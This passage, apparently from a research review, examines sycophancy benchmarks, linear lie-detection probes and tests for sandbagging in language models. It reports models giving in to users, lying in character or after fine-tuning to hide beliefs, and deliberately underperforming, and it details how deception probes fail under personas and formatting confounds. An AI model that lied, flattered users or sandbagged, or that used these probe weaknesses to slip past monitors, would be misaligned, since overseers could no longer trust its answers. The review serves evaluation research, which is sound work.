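| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in open-ended answers. No single correction would convert the multiple-choice scores into open-ended ones. Adding 19.6 points to each, for example, would overstate GPT-5.2's open-ended score by about 17 points and understate Opus 4.6's by 13.

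The layout of the questions may help explain the difference. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes items in which a user gives their background and core beliefs, presents an argument, and asks which of two stances the model supports. If the items are evenly balanced, a model that ignored the user's beliefs would disagree with the user about half the time. In an open-ended answer, it can also discuss both sides and support neither. Opus's 75% would be surprisingly high if every reply had to take a side, so the judge may have counted many neutral replies as not sycophantic. If so, part of the difference comes from neutral replies, which the multiple-choice format does not allow.

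Being able to hedge explains little of the models' improvement on BBQ. It should mainly raise scores on the ambiguous questions, where hedging is correct, but those questions account for only about a fifth of the overall difference. The 28 items with a clear answer also improved, by 8.2 points.

### Format or scoring?

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two formats were scored by different methods. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice replies, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones with a separate set of instructions for each test. The difference between the scores therefore combines two effects:

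judged open-ended − extracted multiple-choice = [judged open-ended − judged multiple-choice] + [judged multiple-choice − extracted multiple-choice]

The bracket with two judged scores is the effect of format, and the other bracket is the effect of changing the scoring method. Gringras measured only the sum of these effects, and attributes the differences to the whole procedure rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

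The judge could have been lenient on sycophancy alone, but not on everything, because general leniency would also have raised the open-ended scores on MMLU and factual recall. Model judges are reliable when they have a reference answer, but opinion questions don't have one. The study's checks don't rule out leniency on sycophancy. A model audited 30 open-ended BBQ replies and found no lenient verdicts, but it did not audit the sycophancy replies. A larger check of 200 replies used material from a different part of the study.

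Running the judge on the multiple-choice replies would supply the missing term with little extra work. But when a reply is just a letter, the judge and the program would probably agree, so this wouldn't show whether the judge scores the longer replies correctly. Testing that would require people to score both sets by the same rules without knowing the format. Researchers could rewrite each chosen option as a sentence, mix these sentences with the open-ended replies, and put replies that take no side in a separate category. Gringras also names a blinded human re-score as the stronger check. For TruthfulQA, such a study would need several hundred questions instead of 30.

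### Restoring lost options

Another experiment in the same study avoids the scoring problem by using one program to score every condition. It tested scaffolds, programs that pass a task through several model calls. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, separate worker calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. In the main study, which covered six models and 60,112 scored replies, this scaffold lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 83.5% to 64.2%.

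Gringras traced a sample of the calls and found the answer options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. The last call still included the original question with its options, so the model had to choose a listed answer using work done mostly without the list.

Gringras then added the answer options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions on five models. The share of the loss recovered is (restored − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce), where "restored" is the score with the options added.

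| Model | Direct (correct of 200) | Map-reduce | Options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For most of these models, much of the apparent loss of truthfulness or fairness disappeared once the workers could see the options. The exact shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and the added instruction may also have helped. This result is compatible with the format comparison, where models did better on TruthfulQA without options, because models there could answer in their own words and didn't have to match their answer to a list at the end.

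The study also measures how reliably an average over several safety tests ranks models. It uses a generalizability coefficient, G, which is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models instead of the particular tests and scaffolds. G ranges from 0, where the ranking would not help predict how the models rank on other tests and scaffolds, to 1, where the ranking would stay the same. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

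That interval is too wide to show whether the average is reliable, partly because only five models had complete data. The estimate rose to 0.58 when Gringras left out the sycophancy test. The calculation uses the scaffold data, in which each test kept a fixed format, so it doesn't measure how much switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions reduces reliability.

### Sycophancy when a user pushes back

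Newer work tests whether models abandon an answer when a user objects to it. One such benchmark, SycEval, reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that SycEval's weaker objections named a specific alternative answer only when they came before the model's answer. They added the alternative to the later versions too and remeasured the effect of timing in both multiple-choice and free-form answers.

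With Llama-3.1-8B, early objections had less effect than late ones, by 33.1 points in multiple choice and 14.4 points in free-form answers. With Qwen3-4B, early objections had more effect, by 20.2 and 5.7 points, though the 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. For each model, the difference had the same direction in both formats but was less than half as large in free-form answers. The two formats used different questions and scoring, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

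Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction that tells the model how to format its reply. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving it from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. The instruction's wording changed slightly with its position, but that does not easily explain why the rates moved in opposite directions, since both models received the same prompts. In free-form answers, where the wording stayed identical, the move lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B.

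One of their multiple-choice results isolates the effect of the reply's form better than Gringras's comparison does. After reacting to the objection, each model answered the same final question with a letter, which a program scored in every condition. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 59.5% of the time when it could react freely, and 80.1% of the time when it had to react with a single letter. The scoring was the same, so it can't explain the increase. The team tested only small models, but the direction matches the larger study, in which every model was more sycophantic when it had to pick an option.

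## Do lie detectors track truth or the form of the text?

Format can affect probes even though they use a model's activations instead of its reply. Probes learn from example texts, and any difference between the honest and deceptive examples besides honesty can become a confound.

### How the training text gives away the label

To build a truth probe, researchers run true and false statements through a model and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. They then fit a classifier to the labels, usually a logistic regression:

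P(true) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, θ and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along that direction. A deception probe is trained on honest and deceptive replies instead of true and false statements.

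The easiest way to get deceptive replies is to ask for them. A developer might have a model explain the seasons once after the instruction "Answer honestly" and once after "Answer dishonestly". The instruction can affect all the activations that follow it, so a probe could separate the honest replies from the dishonest ones perfectly just by detecting the word "dishonestly". Testing the probe on new questions won't reveal this if the same instructions come before them.

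Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". One version is true and the other false, but nobody tells the probe which. The versions also end in different words, and that difference is easy to find in the activations. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions (μ⁺) from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No":

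normalized x⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺, normalized x⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose an activation is 4 for texts ending in "Yes" and −4 for texts ending in "No", and that truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. If the right answer to a question is yes, the activation is 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No". If the right answer is no, it is 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No". With equally many questions of each kind, the "Yes" texts average 4 and the "No" texts average −4. Subtracting each group's average from its texts leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the sign now indicates truth instead of the final word.

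The probe then learns to give each pair of versions probabilities that minimize

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the probe's training loss penalizes pairs whose probabilities don't sum to 1, and the second keeps the probe from always answering 0.5. Across five models and ten data sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. When examples with wrong answers lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

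However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions minimizes this formula as well as truth does. For example, a probe can give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question.

The method also picked up such features in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. Each word was equally common in both versions, so subtracting the averages did not remove it. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes learned her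 opinion instead of the review's. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but it was less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this weakness to an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the yes-or-no difference is gone.

A probe trained on labels won't learn to detect random words, because they don't predict the label, but it can still learn the wrong feature. Suppose the activations have two parts. The first is positive for all true statements and negative for all false ones. The second has the same signs for affirmative statements but the opposite signs for negated ones. If all the training statements are affirmative, the two parts always have the same sign, so the probe may rely on either. A probe that relies on the second will classify the false statement "The tilt of the Earth's axis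 does not cause the seasons" as true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identified a two-dimensional "truth subspace" that separates true from false statements across statement types, topics and model families, according to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can find the part of this subspace that does not depend on negation. This fits Haller and colleagues' finding that probes retrained on negated text worked as well as before.

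### Lies told in character

Role-play is a harder case because a model can fluently state falsehoods in character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes flag such statements or follow the character's views. The study used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompt described the persona but did not say what to answer. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 replies. A model judge filtered the replies, and the first author then checked every question by hand.

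Whether the persona's replies are lies depends on whose belief they are judged against. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's default belief. They sampled five assistant replies to each question and dropped the question if the assistant disagreed with the facts. They count any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even in role-play, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

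A line spoken in character would often not be a lie by the definition Ren and colleagues use in MASK, because it lacks the intent to deceive. A probe that follows the persona may therefore really be detecting what the character holds to be true. A tester still can't use it to learn what the assistant believes.

In the first test, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, so the true replies all come after the assistant prompt and the false ones after a persona prompt. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. The true reply was also the more probable text in 83% of pairs. In the second test, called shared-persona prefill, the researchers insert both replies after the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist persona appears to say in one case that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it in a studio.

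The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank lies as more truthful than true answers. Each row describes what separated honest from deceptive text in the probe's training data. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because one appears in two versions.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
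|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True or false facts, chat layout | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
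| Honest or deceptive reply, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

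Several probes that did well in the first test did much worse when both replies followed the same persona prompt. Inserting a reply that the model would not have written in that context could have caused the drop by itself, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both replies after the assistant prompt. Seven of the nine earlier versions scored higher there than under the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so the persona prompt caused most of the drop.

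### Three confounds

Under the persona prompt, the true answer is less probable than the false one, contradicts the persona's belief, and does not fit the role the prompt asks for. The last three columns of the table show separate tests of these differences, in which truth and the confound are always opposed.

In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, most of them answered falsely, the next false answer is far more probable than the true one. In the persona belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, not 42, but may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the prompt requires a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 breaks this rule because it is written as (13), while the false answer, [11], follows it.

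On the compliance test, a perfect truth detector would score 1 and a perfect obedience detector would score 0. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they responded more to a pair of brackets than to whether simple arithmetic was correct. The probe trained on true or false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032, meaning it ranked the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of pairs.

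The eighth probe, based on "Are you being deceptive?", had erratic scores, ranging from 0.000 on persona belief to 0.956 on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues call it inverted throughout, but reversing its scale would fix the persona belief score and ruin the compliance score.

The compliance result is less general than the Llama figures suggest, since the probe that scored 0.032 on Llama scored 0.989 on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The compliance test also doesn't predict very well which probes fail under a persona, because the same probe scored 0.901 on Llama in the persona test. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character are both forms of compliance, but a probe can evidently be sensitive to only one of them.

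Von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe to avoid these confounds. Its training data contain true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated form. They also contain questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" is labelled honest, although it disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely.

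The training data partly explains the perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests, because it included examples in which the true answer is improbable and goes against the instructions. The researchers themselves say these scores should not be a big surprise. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

A preference for disobedient answers can't explain the new probe's success under the persona, even though the true answer there is always the disobedient one. The probe scored 0.976 under the persona and 0.978 when both replies followed the assistant prompt, where the true answer is the obedient and more probable one.

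Part of the improvement was unrelated to confounds. The plain-text probe in the first row uses the activations at the last token of the statement. Using the end-of-turn marker instead raised its score with the original prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the questions with forced wrong answers to the chat-layout version raised that version's score from 0.899 to 0.981. The new probe still performs poorly in some cases. For example, on Gemma 3, its AUROC for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter was only 0.693 under the shared prompt.

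The three confounds do not explain every failure. The "Did you lie?" probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The model is asked that question after its reply, and the probe uses the activations at its yes-or-no answer. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests and 1.000 when each reply followed its own prompt, but 0.171 under the shared persona. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe was following some other feature quite consistently.

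One possible explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question from the character's point of view. A conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real is lying by that character's standards. The persona belief test should have detected this, but a sentence about Nora's private arithmetic may create a much weaker role than a full persona does.

### New wording and new kinds of lie

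If probes depend on the form of the text, rewording should weaken them. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA and the other on plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance (0.5), on 106 questions reworded in three ways.

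Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much better transfer. One prompt set up a fiction game in which a certain fact was false, and another set up a bluffing game in which the model had to mislead the user. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the model family also changed. To compare models whose activations have different dimensions, Nyoma described each text by how similar its activations were to those of 48 neutral reference prompts.

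These results may not conflict, because the two studies varied different things. Zolfaghari changed the questions and compared two separately trained models. Nyoma changed the prompt that asked the model to lie and compared that model's honest and deceptive replies, using only 24 facts. A probe could detect the game framing in both of Nyoma's lie prompts and still fail on a reworded question.

Something other than wording may also explain Zolfaghari's low scores. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored at least 0.99 on MMLU for four of the five models, although MMLU's questions differ from TruthfulQA's in both wording and subject. If the probes depended on exact phrasing, they should have failed there too. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the models in the paraphrase test may have been fine-tuned with different settings, which could have caused the drop. Asking those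 same models the original questions would show whether it did.

Even the near-perfect scores are hard to interpret. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of a model on data unrelated to honesty, and a probe also told them apart, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated them was almost unrelated to the honesty direction, so this trace of fine-tuning probably doesn't fully explain the near-perfect scores. But the result shows that a probe could tell an honest copy from a dishonest one without any information about truth.

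Nyoma's results have a similar weakness, because the lie prompts were longer than the honest ones. Padding the honest prompts with filler hardly affected transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, two of the three model families. Transfer from Qwen to the third, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma could not determine whether the original Phi-3 score had depended on prompt length or whether the filler had disturbed the model.

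Rift's main measure, residual rank, also depends on the text. It describes how much of the activations remains after removing the eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to answer wrongly every time. The residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high when the first model lied as when the second gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the lies and the correct answers the first model had learned.

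However, only the lying model's prompts contained the trigger, which made them longer. If n tokens contributed n equally strong directions, the residual rank would be 1 − 8/n, so it would rise from 0.20 for ten tokens to 0.33 for twelve. In a later test on a Qwen model, Nyoma matched the lengths by repeating the word "Note:", and the lie still scored higher for all 20 facts. This is evidence against length being the only cause, but a repeated word probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction of the same length.

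Nearly all of these lies came from instructions or from training on wrong answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues separated instructed deception from spontaneous deception, which occurred without a request. In their scenarios, a model had damaging information and could disclose or conceal it. The detector scored the deceptive reply above the truthful reply to the same scenario 90% to 100% of the time when the deception was instructed, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter one.

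The detector seems to respond to the request for a lie, but the spontaneous lies were also harder cases. Many misled by omission or euphemism. One reply labeled deceptive disclosed that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, in nearly the same words as the truthful reply. A detector can't reasonably be expected to tell those two apart, and some apparent misses may be labeling errors.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better detection with Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and one trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The spontaneous scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive, which may have produced plainer lies. They also gave little indication of whether the reply would be deceptive, since a probe trained and tested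 just before the reply began had an AUROC of only 0.604.

Luikham's figures show that instructed and spontaneous deception share something that doesn't depend on an instruction to lie. The figures are probably a little too high, because 0.918 was the best result among several choices of token, and the study used one model. A model judge also assigned the labels for spontaneous deception. Training on spontaneous lies still seems safer, because the prompt then contains no instruction to lie that the probe could learn to detect.

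### Models trained to hide a belief

A deceptive model might lie because of its training, without being prompted to. To imitate this, researchers fine-tune models to deny something they know. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such test models and found limited evidence that most hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to give a false answer by reflex isn't lying, so a detector that fails to flag it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

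Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and looked for evidence of the hidden beliefs. One model, for example, treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also gave the gender models new tasks that would indirectly reveal the belief, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the wording depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 used the trained gender in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

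The table compares how the same detectors perform on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
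| Probe trained on honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for the two probes. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and these thresholds worked poorly on the trained models. The first probe still scored lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its classifications were barely better than guessing.

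The form of the replies may explain part of the remaining drop. The honest comparison questions ask about things the model doesn't know, such as the user's age or hair color, so the lie "I don't know your gender" has nearly the same form as the honest reply "I don't know your age." Cooney and colleagues also used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same denials about gender. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated-questions detector were still near chance, so this kind of lie was hard for them even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure.

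A model judge that could see the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the comparison favors the judge because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to select the lies. They point out that proving a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a verified test set contains only lies that some method can detect. Lies that leave no trace in the reasoning might be harder for every detector.

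### What would show that a detector tracks belief

A stronger test would keep the words the same and change only the belief. Researchers could train one model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it, and another to give the same denials without knowing it. A detector that tracks belief should flag "I don't know your gender" from the first model and accept it from the second. Zolfaghari's results show that this test needs several models of each kind, including some trained on unrelated data, because a probe might otherwise recognize one model's fine-tuning.

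Testers should also include questions on which the model's default belief is false. Von Klinski and colleagues removed these, so their data can't distinguish a probe for what the assistant believes from a probe for what is true. If a model consistently says that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, a belief detector should accept that statement and flag the correct explanation as a lie. Many developers would prefer a fact-checker, which would flag the misconception instead.

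The remedy for layout effects is to include both honest and deceptive replies in every layout, as in the two-by-two designs used for probes of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). The detector's score should then stay about the same whether a layout usually goes with honesty or deception.

These tests do not cover Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. To test that, researchers need to alter the activations and see whether the answers change. Luikham added a direction found in instructed deception to prompts that contained no request to lie, and the average fabrication score from a model judge rose from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. But the directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. Nyoma found a direction that detected lies well, but adding it produced no plausible lie in eight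 attempts. The direction that best detects deception may therefore differ from the one that controls it.

Changing how much a model lies is also different from changing what it believes. In the gender example, researchers could try to find and remove the activations that represent the user as female. If the French translations then lost their feminine forms, the model would no longer be using the belief. Its statement "I don't know your gender" would be honest, and a detector that tracks belief should stop flagging it even though the wording is the same.

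## Can deliberate underperformance be told from a preference for certain letters?

Testers who can't see a model's activations have to judge it by its answers. A low score alone doesn't show that a model is sandbagging, because a weak model and a capable one that is deliberately underperforming can both get 20% of the questions right. Psychologists use the below-chance test to detect faked impairment by checking whether a score is too low for ignorance to explain.

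*The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a two-choice test used with suspects who claim not to remember a crime. The examiner asks questions about the crime, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, and looks for a score far below 50%.

The same logic applies to questions with more options. A model that guesses on n questions with k options each will get n/k right on average, with a standard deviation of

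√[n × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k)]

Someone guessing at random on 500 ten-option questions would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √45 ≈ 6.7. A score of 30 is about three standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would score 30 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests.

Ten options weaken the inference, however. With two options, a model that recognizes the wrong answer also knows the right one, but with ten it can avoid the right answer by recognizing any one of the nine wrong ones. It might know that ocean tides don't cause the seasons without knowing what does. A score far below chance can show that a model is using the content of the options, but not that it knows the correct answers.

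The test also misses many people who fake an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, the test catches 40% to 60% of them and correctly passes about 95% of genuine performers. Some 45% to 50% of those who fake deliberately mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores near chance.

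Psychologists therefore use other evidence too. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 drawings and recognizing fewer than 45 counts as a sign of faking, although guessing would give only 25. The high cutoff works because patients with real memory disorders do well on this test. Researchers testing a new language model have no comparable group, honest but impaired, on which to base a cutoff. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* summarizes common criteria for diagnosing malingering, which also require a substantial external incentive to fake.

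### Small models told to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. One instruction told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model.

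The plan was to continue with the method if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance under that instruction. After correction for running 12 tests, a combination had to have 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500 to qualify. None did, and the lowest score was 78 correct answers (15.6%), for Llama in law.

Half of the combinations were unlikely to pass even if the model was deliberately underperforming. Llama normally got 27.4% of the physics questions right, which means it could answer about 19% without guessing. If it had deliberately missed all of those and guessed on the rest, it would still have scored about 8%, or 40 correct. The same problem affects all three models in physics and law. In psychology and economics, the models could answer enough questions that consistent avoidance had a reasonable chance of showing up, but it didn't.

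The instruction to do badly had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's average accuracy fell from about 40% to 26%, largely because its answers moved to the middle letters, with 31.8% on E and 26.1% on F. In physics, its accuracy fell by 22.7 points on questions where A was correct but rose by 32.7 points where E was correct.

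Another instruction was to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy then fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's to 3.0% in psychology and economics, while Llama's stayed above 10% in every subject. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid correct answers, but they hadn't done so when told to underperform.

The models could have scored this low without knowing the right answers. Qwen normally got 33.8% of the physics questions right. If it had avoided the correct answer on those and guessed on the others, it would have scored about 6.6%, but it scored 3.0%. It may have rejected implausible options on questions it couldn't answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is roughly 5 correct answers against 11, out of the approximately 167 questions per subject on which each model received this instruction.

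### Rotating the options

The first study left the options in their original order, so Llama might have favored E and F because of what those options tended to contain. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli gave the models the same 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and with them rotated by one to nine places.

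When instructed to underperform, Llama chose each letter at nearly the same rate after the answers were rotated among the letters. It picked E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, F 17.2% and 17.5%, and G 12.1% and 12.8%. After rotation, its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Only a preference for letters or positions plausibly explains such a stable distribution, but the design doesn't separate the two because the letters always appeared in alphabetical order.

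The content of the options still affected Llama's answers. It chose E on about half of all the rotated questions but on 72.1% of those where E was correct. Both figures would have been about 50% if it had ignored the content, and it would have chosen E less often when E was correct if it had been avoiding correct answers.

This helps explain the ambiguous result of the preregistered test, which compared Llama's answers to each question before and after the options were rotated. Confirming that Llama followed position required, among other conditions, that it repeat the same letter on more than 50% of the questions. Llama repeated the letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. A model that drew letters at random with Llama's frequencies, without reading the options, would repeat the letter on about 31% of the questions and match the moved content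 on about 8%. Llama exceeded that baseline by more on content matches than on letter repeats. These results fit a strong general preference for a few letters, with some attention to the options, better than they fit a fixed letter for each question.

To summarize how concentrated the letters are, Cacioli uses normalized response-position entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 10

Here p_i is the share of answers that are letter i. The result is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally, 0.30 if it splits its answers evenly between two, and 0 if it always picks the same one. When Llama was instructed to underperform, its entropy was 0.793 in the first study and 0.681 in the second. Cacioli notes this difference but doesn't explain it.

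The difference can't come from the rotation, because both figures are for the original order. Both studies also used the same questions and the same model with the same numerical compression, and the model always gave its most probable answer. Yet the share of E answers rose from 31.8% in the first study to 51.2% in the second, and normal accuracy fell from about 40% to 38.0%. The most likely cause seems to be a change in the prompt or in how the program read the replies. A third study by Cacioli used the same questions and found an entropy of 0.696 and 49.6% of answers at E, close to the second study. The concentration on a few letters is therefore repeatable, but its strength probably depends on details of the set-up that the papers don't report.

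### Letter preference as a warning sign

A preference for certain letters pulls a model's score toward chance, not below it, so a test for below-chance scores won't detect it. If the correct answers are spread evenly over ten letters, a model that chooses by letter alone will score 10%, whichever letter it favors. But the preference itself could be a warning sign of deliberate underperformance. The entropy of Llama's letter choices fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform, while Qwen, which ignored the instruction, showed no drop.

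Orthey and colleagues found something similar in people. They asked 73 students to feign red-green color blindness over 100 trials while trying to look as if they were guessing. The total score couldn't expose them in the standard version of the test. But people who try to produce a random sequence switch between right and wrong answers too often, and checking for this excess switching gave an AUROC of 0.69. The pattern of answers therefore helped detect feigning when the score couldn't, but not reliably enough for a diagnosis.

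The third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), tested six instructions on Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results for the older model. The last column is the correlation between getting a question right normally and getting it right under the instruction. A positive value means the model still tended to get the questions it knew right, while consistent avoidance would make the value negative. (The paper reports it with the opposite sign, as a correlation with difficulty.)

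| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of the most common letter | Correlation with normal results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 0.971 | 14.4% | – |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | 0.922 | 23.2% | 0.57 |
| Underperform | 21.7% | 0.696 | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | 53.3% | 0.18 |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | 0.859 | 32.7% | 0.12 |
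| Find the likely correct answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | 99.9% | −0.07 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% | 0.803 | 35.5% | 0.17 |

When the prompt most clearly asked the model to avoid correct answers, it chose option I on 99.9% of the questions, and its accuracy was 9.9%, about what guessing would give. It also chose I every time the prompt contained instructions about the reply format but no question. Cacioli suggests that a two-step instruction may be too hard for a model this small, but tested only this one. The model may therefore have chosen I because it failed to carry out the instruction, rather than because it found a clever way to underperform.

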